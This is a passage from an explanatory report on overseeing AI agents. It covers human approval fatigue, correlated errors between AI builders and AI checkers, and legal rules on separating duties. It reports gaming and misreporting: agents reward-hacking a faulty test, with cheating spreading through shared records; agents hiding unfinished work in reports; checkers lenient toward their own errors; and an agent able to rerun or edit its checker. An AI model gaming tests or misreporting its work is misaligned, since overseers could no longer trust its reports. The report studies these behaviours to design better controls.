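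A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the agent deserves trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examined how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A company that relaxes its controls because the finance manager has approved the agent's last 500 payments may be relying on approvals the manager gave without checking the payments.

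### Review when output doubles

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's monthly total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because the number of developers also grew. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average reviewer's load doubled.

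| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

People commented on more pull requests after the target than before, but they could not keep up with the growth. For every 100 pull requests before the target there were about 310 afterwards, and the number with human comments rose from 39 to 65. The drop in their share, from 39% to 21%, therefore does not show that reviewers became lazy. Pull requests with no human review at all rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without a comment roughly doubled. An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading, but the increase suggests that most of the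 extra work went into such approvals.

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) already merged changes did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because much more broken code should have led to more reverts. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging a change written with AI.

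Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverts the change that caused it. He and colleagues point out that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The equivalent measure in accounts would be the share of payments that the company later recalls. If the company pays $48,000 for 340 units and nobody counts the boxes, a short delivery would not lead to a recall, so the measure would show no error. A stable revert rate is weakest as evidence when people are reading less, because they are the people who would have noticed the faults.

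*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human review in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. When a pull request showed no sign of AI use, someone other than its author reviewed it about 80% of the time, and this rate stayed level from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was usually lower, by a median of about 8 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Among the heaviest users of agents, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use. It later fell below 30%, so the agents probably worsened an existing habit.

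People sometimes review AI's work more closely than other work. At the company with the doubled output, pull requests written with AI received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. It also cites findings that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that people who get involved are often steering the agent rather than judging its work, which makes them authors and not independent approvers.

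### What partial reading does to the miss rate

Suppose the finance manager has too many payments to read, so he or she properly checks one in five, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread. The manager misses 10% of the errors in the payments that are read and all of the errors in the rest, so the overall miss rate is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 82%. If one payment in ten contains an error, 8.2% of all payments are approved with an error. A manager who read every payment with the same care would approve 1% with an error.

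The company's files show no difference between these two managers. Each has approved every payment by name, with a date and time.

A manager who picks the payments most likely to contain errors catches more of them. Suppose the fifth that the manager reads contains 60% of the errors because it consists of large payments, new suppliers and changed bank details. The manager catches 90% of that 60%, or 54% of all errors, so the miss rate drops to 46%. The reading time stays the same if each payment takes equally long.

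| Approver | Miss rate | Payments that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 10% | 1.0% |
| Reads a well-chosen fifth | 46% | 4.6% |
| Reads a random fifth | 82% | 8.2% |
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 10.0% |

Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, which would put them near the bottom of this table. The people in Yan's experiment who approved every action would fall a little above the well-chosen fifth. Neither result comes from invoices, so they give only a rough idea of where a real approver might fall.

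The table also assumes that payments contain the same number of errors whether or not somebody will check them. People may take less care when they expect a colleague to catch their mistakes, which nursing researchers call diffusion of responsibility. With a miss rate of 82%, a small increase in errors would cancel out the approver's work. If preparers made errors in 12.2% of payments instead of 10%, then 12.2% × 0.82 = 10% would go out wrong, the same as with careful preparation and no approver. An agent may not relax in this way, but a department manager who knows that finance will check the payment may give the agent looser instructions or skip reading its report.

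Even the 10% in the first row assumes that the documents reveal the error, which they don't if nobody counted the delivery.

### Whether routine approval is worth keeping

Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the financial infrastructure company Infineo, argues in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that approval turns into a habit once requests become routine. Garcia's own team has an AI system that can produce dozens of pull requests a day, and a person must approve each one. If 99% of what reviewers see is fine, Garcia says, they get used to approving and miss the request they should question. Garcia considers overwhelmed reviewers a bigger threat to ordinary organisations than agents that set out to deceive them.

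A more basic objection is that a worthless approval can do harm. It puts a person's name on a payment that nobody examined. Auditors, managers and the people preparing the payments may then not look for errors themselves, because they rely on a check that catches one in six.

Defenders of human approval mostly accept this account of what goes wrong, but conclude that approval should be reserved for the actions that most need it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping. It recommends stopping the agent only for decisions that a person's judgment could change, and giving that person enough context to decide. Under AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, the agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone,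 notifies an operator while carrying out medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. If nobody answers in time, the system asks someone else or, typically, blocks the action.

The medical dispute has followed much the same course. After Koyama and colleagues published their review, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, agreed that good studies were lacking. But in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, it defended the checks as long as hospitals use them judiciously.

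Some evidence supports the defenders. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. People can evidently say no when a decision is worth their time. The comparison is loose, because users may reject a plan over taste, and a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. The optional checks in Sydney fit the same pattern, as does the human maintainer's rejection of an agent's code in the UK AI Security Institute's incident.

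In Yan's experiment, cutting the number of requests did not make people better at refusing, which counts against the simplest version of the defence. But all the participants saw the same one-line descriptions, so the experiment didn't test whether better information helps. AWS offers no test of its own recommendations either.

Payments are hard to sort into risk tiers. AWS places financial transactions in the higher-risk group, so an accounts department that followed its baseline would still have to approve every invoice. The company could set a limit by amount, but a dishonest manager could then split the $48,000 invoice into two of $24,000 to stay under a $25,000 limit. A better scheme would add up the payments to each supplier before applying the limit. The payment system would release small invoices when the order, an independent count and the bill agree, and send every mismatch to a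 person. Fixed rules are harder to manipulate than an AI model, and AWS advises against leaving the sorting to a model that reads the same untrusted documents as the agent, because a forged invoice could cause it to classify the payment as routine.

The critics are right about how most organisations practise approval. A person who clicks through hundreds of one-line requests is a weak control, and a company should not count that person as a second pair of eyes. But nobody has shown that a finance manager checking ten disputed invoices against the warehouse's figures would do equally badly. Anthropic promotes automatic checks but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

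### Changes that might help

A company that keeps human approval can change what the approver sees, and in what order. The evidence for the various changes is uneven.

In a blind first judgment, the approver reaches an answer before seeing the agent's. The payment system could show the finance manager the count of 340 and the agreed price of $120, have the manager calculate what the company owes, and reveal the agent's figure of $48,000 only after the manager enters $40,800. The reasoning for this is strong, because it removes the priming that affected nearly all of the required checks in Sydney, and a manager who has to enter a number can't approve by reflex. Direct evidence is lacking, because the hospital studies rarely observed an independent check, let alone measured its effect. The Sydney experience also suggests that the software has to enforce the order, since the judgment is no longer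 blind if the manager has already received the agent's summary by email.

There is better evidence for showing approvers the original documents instead of the agent's report, although most of it is indirect. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents usually failed to disclose unfinished work in their reports. Dai and colleagues' program for comparing two records caught a far larger share of alterations than people who read only one. These results suggest giving the approver a comparison of independent records with any mismatches marked. AWS's list for a review request includes the agent's reasoning and an assessment of the action's impact. Both are useful, but if the agent writes them, they are part of its report, and the approver still needs an independent record, such as the warehouse's count.

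*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that extra transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, because practitioners already have to work through changes, logs and records of the agent's reasoning. For the parts invoice, four figures from four named sources would probably help the finance manager more than the agent's complete log.

Seeded errors are false items that a company deliberately places among real ones to see whether the approver catches them. Seeding is the best-supported way to measure approvers. Anthropic's 13.6% came from a seeded command, and the medical simulations also used planted errors. *Opioid Room of Horrors* also showed which kinds of error people missed. For example, only 55% of participants noticed that the patient had a documented allergy to the drug. These experiments did not test whether seeding also makes approvers more alert.

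A finance department could add 50 seeded invoices to a few months' work, some with a quantity above the warehouse count and others with a changed bank account. If the manager approves 20 of them, the estimated miss rate is 40%. With only 50 invoices, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%, but even at 26% the company couldn't rely on the manager alone. The payment system has to block the seeded invoices whatever the manager decides, just as Anthropic made sure that approving the dangerous command never ran it. Somebody outside the approval process should choose the invoices and keep the list, because if the agent prepared them, it would know which payments the company was watching.

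## Using another AI as the checker

If a test using invoices with planted errors shows that the finance manager misses 40% of them, the company may consider having a second AI agent do the check. An AI checker can read every invoice in full and doesn't get tired at the end of the month. GitHub already lets administrators count an AI's approval towards the number of approvals a change needs. Tracing can confirm that the checker works for someone other than the requester, but not that it will notice what the purchasing agent missed. That depends on how often the two fail on the same invoice.

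### When one invoice defeats both agents

The product *e* × *m* holds only if the two failures are independent. If they are related, it needs a second term:

P(both fail) = *e* × *m* + *ρ* × √(*e*(1 − *e*) × *m*(1 − *m*))

Here *e* is the agent's error rate, and *m* is the share of all invoices on which the checker would miss an error if there were one. The correlation *ρ* (rho) is the rate of joint failures minus *e* × *m*, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which is the square root in the formula. It is 0 when the failures are unrelated. When *e* and *m* are equal, it is 1 if both agents fail on exactly the same invoices.

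If both rates are 10% and *ρ* is 0, the result is 1%. If *ρ* is 0.5, it rises to 5.5%. The checker then misses 55% of the agent's errors, although it would miss only 10% of random errors. A company that tests the checker with randomly seeded errors will therefore overrate it. The seeded invoices need to contain the kind of mistake the agent makes, such as accepting a short delivery because the paperwork lists the full quantity.

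| Checker | *m* | *ρ* | Payments that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reliable as the agent, unrelated failures | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| As reliable as the agent, related failures | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Less reliable, mostly unrelated failures | 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% |
| Unreliable, unrelated failures | 60% | 0 | 6.0% |

A checker that fails twice as often can be the better choice if it fails on different invoices from the agent it checks, but one that fails most of the time is a poor choice no matter how independent it is.

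Two agents can fail together because they share training, instructions, a conversation or documents. In the case of the 400 units, they could both be wrong simply because they relied on the same supplier's delivery note, even if different companies made them.

### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The result should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

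In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The programs then ran on a million random test cases, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of them. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, compared with the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would have produced if the failures had been independent.

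About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults involved students from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. Others checked only one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who never speak to each other get the same parts wrong.

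In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Changing the agent system often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different systems in which both had failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. Many of these programs had used the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

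Majority voting still reduced average failures per million cases, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and the other two programs in a group could easily outvote it. Voting did little about the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed in 419 cases.

Mixing models reduces the overlap in failures but doesn't remove it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Groups of five solutions achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%.

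### An experiment with a builder and two verifiers

Voting compares several attempts at the same task, whereas a checker examines one agent's finished work. Sion and April (2026) tested checking more directly in *Who Verifies the Builder?* The builder, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a specification and a few sample tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, then had up to five rounds to make all the tests pass.

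A verifier then wrote a separate set of tests. In one arrangement, the verifier was the same model in a new session without the builder's conversation or tests. In another, it was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each verifier first wrote tests from the specification without seeing the program. The researchers froze these tests, then showed the verifier the program so that it could add more.

The builder wrote three small services, for documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. To measure how well the tests found faults, the researchers used 46 faulty versions of these services, each made by planting one fault in a correct reference program. A set of tests counted as finding a fault if at least one valid test failed on the faulty version. The researchers repeated the process five times for each service.

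| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room bookings | Equipment loans | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Another provider's model | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The fresh verifier's miss rate was 4.6%, compared with 14.9% for the builder's own tests. Before the main runs, Sion and April had registered the hypotheses that the fresh verifier would find more faults than the builder's tests and that the two verifiers would differ. Compared with the builder's tests, the fresh verifier found 11 faults more often, one less often and 34 equally often (*p* = 0.006). It did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 faults and tied with it on the other 33 (*p* = 0.0005).

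One of the faults shows a gap in the builder's tests. When a customer's payment request times out and the customer tries again, the service uses a code attached to the request to avoid charging twice. The code has to be tied to the customer rather than the login session, or a customer who logs in again could be charged twice. The builder programmed this correctly in every run but never tested it, so its tests would have missed a later change that broke it. The fresh verifier's tests sometimes caught such a change.

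When verifiers wrote tests before seeing the program, they also found gaps in the specification, reporting at least one open question in 91% of these runs. Similarly, an AI checker that reads the purchasing policy before seeing the agent's report might ask what counts as proof of delivery.

#### False alarms and a faulty test program

Verifiers can also reject good work. Tests that wrongly failed a correct program made up 0.7% of the tests when the same model verified in a fresh context and 2.3% when GPT-5.5 did.

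At first the problem looked much larger, because the researchers' own software ran every test without inputs, so tests that needed inputs failed on every program. This defect explained 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had seemed invalid. The builder agent exposed it by refusing to change its code and pointing out the missing inputs.

The defect hardly affected the detection results, because the researchers had excluded the invalid tests. When they ran those tests properly, the fresh verifier found 96% of the faults, the builder 85% and GPT-5.5 87%. The defect mattered more for release decisions. If a single failed test had blocked a release, the fresh verifier would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, and in 8 of 15 even after the repair.

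Rare false alarms add up when a checker applies many tests. If each of 100 tests has an independent 0.7% chance of a false alarm, about half of all correct programs will fail at least one. In an accounts department, each false alarm would go to the finance manager, whose time the AI checker was supposed to save.

#### What the experiment could not measure

Every program the builder produced in the 15 runs was correct, and the researchers and two other AI models planted all the faults. The experiment suggests that a fresh verifier tests more thoroughly, but it therefore can't show how often that verifier would miss the builder's own mistakes, which is what *ρ* describes and what matters for the 400 units.

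The fresh verifier also used a median of about 126,000 tokens (the units in which AI models read and write text) on top of what the builder had used. The builder had no comparable budget for more testing, so part of the difference may come from this extra work. GPT-5.5 used about 70,000 tokens as a verifier, which could also explain some of its weaker result.

### How a fresh context can help a model check itself

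Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that shape its responses, but each response also depends on the text the copy is given. The purchasing agent's conversation may already include "400 units received" and the reasoning behind it. If the agent reviews its work in the same conversation, it starts from that conclusion. A fresh copy that sees only the order, the invoice and the warehouse records has to work out from them how many units arrived.

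*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. Models were more likely to overlook a risky or incorrect action when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own than when a user presented the same action in a new context. Telling a model that it had written the action did not by itself have this effect, so removing the author's name from the work is no substitute for starting a new session.

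The checker also has a narrower job. A purchasing agent has to complete an order, while its checker can spend the whole session checking whether 400 units arrived. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a second session of the same model can find new errors by concentrating on one claim, looking up a source the first session never opened, or comparing several attempts that disagree.

A fresh context can't remove an error that comes from the model's weights. If training has led a model to treat a delivery note as proof of delivery, a fresh copy will probably do so too. The benefit of a fresh context may also be small. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, on a scale that combines how many errors a reviewer finds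 with how many of its findings are right. The difference was not significant.

### Whether a different provider's model is better

GPT-5.5 may have done worse because it writes weaker tests, whoever built the program. Sion and April acknowledge that comparing two models can't separate the effect of the provider from the effect of skill, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from using another provider.

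| | Claude verifies | GPT verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude builds | 95.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT builds | Not tested | Not tested |

Filling the empty row could help separate the explanations. If Claude also found more faults when GPT was the builder, skill would be the more likely reason. If each model missed more of its own errors than the other model did, a checker from a different provider would be worth having. Even then, the test would have to use faults the builders had made themselves, and a general conclusion would require more than two models.

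Larger comparisons mostly favour checkers from other model families, at least among older models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more often the answers a checker accepted were correct than answers overall. For instance, if 90% of all invoices were correct and 95% of accepted ones were, the gain would be 5 percentage points. Models gained least from checking themselves and most from checking other families' answers. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more likely one was to accept the other's wrong answers. The strongest models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already checked their work while writing it.

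Models from different providers still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. If a checker recalculates what the company owes and makes a mistake too, the agent's error will still show up as a mismatch unless both reach the same wrong amount. Models from the same developer were slightly more likely to agree on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed on them more often, even across developers, so the best available checker may share many of the best agent's mistakes.

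*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) directly estimates the correlation between the errors of models from three providers, at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If *ρ* were 0.77 for invoices and both rates were 10%, about 7.9% of payments would go out wrong, compared with 10% with no checker. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once, and the size of a forecasting error is not the same as a missed invoice.

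Differences in skill complicate these comparisons. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors of the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Song also found that a lightweight model from another provider did no better than the original model. A company that picks a cheap outside model to gain independence may get the unreliable checker in the earlier table.

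Combining a review by the original model with one by a different model may work better than using only one kind of checker. In Song's experiment, one fresh review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's skill rather than the mixture. The same-model records are also flawed. Song excluded one set of reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them, and could not check the rest against the model's original output.

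### Do models favour their own work?

A checker might also be lenient because it prefers its own style. Simple comparisons exaggerate this preference, since a model's high scores for its own answers may be deserved. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares those scores with separate judgments of the answers' quality.

Once researchers control for quality, the results vary too much to support a general rule that AI judges favour themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed almost no preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text over other models'. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which used human ratings and other models as controls, found that most of the judges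 it tested favoured related models.

For invoices, accepting a wrong answer matters more than choosing between two acceptable ones. *Verification Mirage* (2026) looked only at wrong answers, all to questions about medical images, and hid which model had written each one. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even after the analysis allowed for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. This supports using a different model as the checker where a capable one is available. It also shows that a model can be lenient towards its own mistakes without being told that they are its own.

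### Giving the checkers different information

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system that gives each agent access to different documents. One agent, the Composer, drafts a text from source documents. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects claims they don't support. The Critic sees the draft and the assignment but not the sources, so it has to judge whether the text makes sense to a reader who doesn't know the evidence. Software enforces this restriction by giving the Critic no tool that can open the sources. A draft goes back to the Composer until it passes the Corroborator and scores at least 85 out of 100 with the Critic.

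The system completed 69% of 474 writing tasks. The Corroborator judged that 52% of 733 documents contained at least one unsupported claim. Among the 98 projects with complete reviews, the Critic's scores rose by an average of 25 points, a relative improvement of 79%. Projects took 4.3 rounds on average, and completed projects cost about $0.29 each.

In one task, a user asked for a literature review but supplied only a list of search results. The Composer first invented themes for the review, and the Corroborator rejected them. The Composer later produced a plain list of the papers, which the Corroborator passed but the Critic gave only 28 points. On the fourth attempt, the Composer refused to invent a review and suggested four alternatives, and the Critic gave it 85. Together, the two checkers discouraged both fabrication and empty answers.

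The figures can't show that dividing the information caused the improvement, because Waites had no comparison group in which one agent saw everything. All the agents also came from one model family. The Corroborator and the Critic supplied the verdicts and scores, no outside experts confirmed them, and the Composer may have learned what the Critic favored. A checker that tossed a coin would produce the same nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that Waites treats as a sign of real quality control. The system wrote most of the paper about itself, under human direction, as Waites discloses at the start.

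The Critic would find the agent's report on the $48,000 invoice coherent, and the Corroborator would object only if its sources included the receiving clerk's count.

### How cheating spreads between separate agents

Even agents that start out separate can influence each other through shared records. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which a correct program would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and required the agent to report the problem if it couldn't finish honestly.

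Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams with a shared file that listed teammates' earlier submissions and marked each as accepted or rejected. When the file contained a cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Each agent worked in its own copy of the task, so the influence came through the shared file.

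Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the submissions. It approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them then cheated. The reviewer and the other agents used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the reviewer's success suggests that instructions can greatly affect how a model treats cheating.

An early warning worked better than a late one. When an honest teammate described the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat was not marked as accepted in the file, and 82% did if it was. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance removed only part of its influence, reducing cheating from 96% to 68%.

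Cheating spread less when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents that had not. After a handover, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

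Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so the percentages don't predict results for invoices. The experiments do show that separate sessions are not enough if agents can read each other's work. If the company's files contain dozens of approved payments in which a delivery note was accepted in place of a count, the purchasing agent and its checker may both treat them as precedents.

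### Which kinds of separation matter

| What is separate | What it means for the $48,000 invoice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The checker sees the receiving clerk's count | Follows from the task; Waites's system had no comparison group |
| Context | The checker starts without the purchasing agent's conversation or report | Sion and April and Khullar and colleagues found a benefit; Song found no clear one |
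| Instructions | Finance tells the checker to look for reasons not to pay | Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat |
| Control | The purchasing agent cannot start, configure or stop the checker | No direct experiment |
| Model | The checker uses a different model | Mixed, and hard to separate from skill |

The company should first give the checker the information it needs. Without the count, even a very capable checker from another provider will find 400 on every document. A simple program can flag the difference once it has the count, so the company may not need an AI checker for that step.

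Reviewing in a fresh context takes little more than another run of the model, so a company has few reasons to have an agent review its work in the conversation that produced it. The new session should receive the original records rather than the agent's summary, and it should receive earlier approvals as examples only if somebody has verified them.

The checker should have separate instructions because a rule given to both agents can lead them to make the same error. If the company tells both agents that a delivery note proves receipt, they will agree on the wrong figure. The purchasing agent should also be unable to edit the checker's instructions, which is something Copilot's coding agent might do.

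Sion and April argue that the builder's software should not start, configure or end the verifier, and that nobody should reward the verifier for approving. To see why the first point matters, suppose a checker has a 10% chance of passing a bad invoice each time it runs, independently of earlier runs. A purchasing agent that can run it five times and submit only the best result has a 41% chance of getting the invoice approved. The payment system should therefore start the checker itself, keep every verdict, and send the invoice to a person after a rejection.

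Changing the model is worth trying once the other separations are in place, because it addresses errors that come from the weights. To measure the benefit, a company could collect 100 mistakes that people have found in the purchasing agent's invoices, give each candidate checker the records that were available at the time, and count how many mistakes each one misses. The test should also include correct invoices, since a checker that rejects everything would miss no mistakes. If the purchasing agent's own model misses 55 and another provider's model misses 30 without raising many more false alarms, the company has a good reason to use the other provider's model.

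## What standards and laws require when an agent holds a duty

The company may not be allowed to replace the finance manager with another provider's model, even if the model misses fewer bad invoices. Some rules require a second human. Others require separate roles or departments, and many require only that the controls work and leave the organisation to decide how. Much of the wording is older than AI agents and assumes that people hold the duties.

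### US federal rules on separating duties

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security controls written for US federal computer systems and also used by many companies. Control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals it needs to separate, and to set up access to its systems to support that separation. An agency buying the 400 units might decide that nobody who enters invoices may release payments, and give the two tasks to accounts with different permissions.

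AC-5 lets each organisation decide which duties to separate. An agency that sees no conflict between recording deliveries and entering invoices can let one account do both and still formally comply. NIST is more specific about security staff, saying that those who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit functions. Whoever grants an agent's permissions should therefore not also manage the logs of its actions. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, lists AC-5 for moderate- and high-impact systems, so an agency might not have to apply it to a low-impact system.

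GAO's internal control standards, which federal managers call the Green Book, are looser still. The current edition took effect with fiscal year 2026, according to GAO's *The Green Book*. In its 2024 draft of that edition, GAO said that the 17 principles are requirements, while the "attributes" under each principle are guidance on applying it. Segregation of duties comes under Principle 10, on designing control activities. An agency therefore needs controls that address its risks, but not a fixed number of people. If it gave an agent all four duties, it would have to show that something else, such as an independent count of goods, kept the risk down.

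### Financial reporting by US companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404, managers of companies listed in the US must assess each year whether their internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, the external auditor also gives an opinion on whether that control is effective.

Managers have to base the assessment on a recognised framework. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, the most common is the 2013 framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting, finance and audit associations. Under this framework, segregation of duties is a normal part of control, but organisations may use alternatives where they cannot practically separate duties. Neither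 the law nor the framework requires two people for every payment.

Controls must give reasonable assurance that the accounts are right. Managers cannot call them effective if a gap could plausibly let through a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to investors, even if no such error has happened yet. For a large company, $7,200 is trivial, but an agent that accepts delivery notes as proof of receipt may do so with every supplier. If suppliers bill the company $300 million a year for parts, and 2% of that is for parts that never arrived, the company overpays by $6 million.

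### Two votes on a German loan

Banks in Germany have a stricter rule for lending. BaFin, the financial supervisor, sets minimum requirements for banks' risk management in a circular. The current version, BaFin's *MaRisk* (2026), keeps a section on the separation of functions and voting in the credit business. In earlier versions, a loan that carried significant risk needed two votes in favour, one from the front office, which deals with the customer and proposes the loan, and one from the back office, which judges the risk independently. The two departments had to stay separate up to the level of the management board. If a committee decided, the front office could not outvote the back office. A bank could accept a single vote for loans it classed as low-risk.

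Two signatures from the front office would satisfy an ordinary four-eyes rule but not this one, because both signers would work for the department that wants to make the loan. An equivalent rule for the 400 units would require one vote from the department that ordered the parts and one from finance, and would not let the department overrule finance.

Small banks have long been able to avoid the full separation. The earlier conditions included a credit volume of at most €100 million and only two senior managers, according to an article on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' commentary. BaFin's consultation draft for the new version made such exemptions easier to use. It also excluded the largest banks from the circular, because the European Central Bank supervises them directly.

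### Two people for a biometric match

The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires checks by two human beings, but only for remote biometric identification systems. These systems recognise people from their faces, voices or other physical features by comparing those features with a database, without the people's active involvement. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act or make a decision based on such an identification until at least two human beings have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, as the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out.

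The European Commission's examples of covered systems include one that compares a stadium's camera footage with a database to find out who took part in a fight at a football match. The stadium would need two people to confirm a match before it banned anyone. A face scanner at the gate that checks for people already banned falls outside the rule, because visitors step in front of it to get in. Unlocking a phone and logging in to a bank account also fall outside it, because the wording given in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)* excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

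Even within this narrow field, the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most obvious users of such systems, so these exceptions could exclude many of the cases the requirement would otherwise cover.

The two people may also not be fully independent. *Recital 73*, an explanatory recital of the Act reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows both to come from the same organisation and one to be the person operating the system. It adds that an automatic log of the two verifications could be sufficient. Such a log can show that two people entered a verification, but not that the second looked at the face before hearing the first one's opinion. In Sydney, almost none of the nurses' required second checks were independent.

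Article 14(5) does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a law amending the Act came into force a few days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 113*. The amending law, which the institute publishes as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of Article 14. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the requirements will cover systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them after the new date. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

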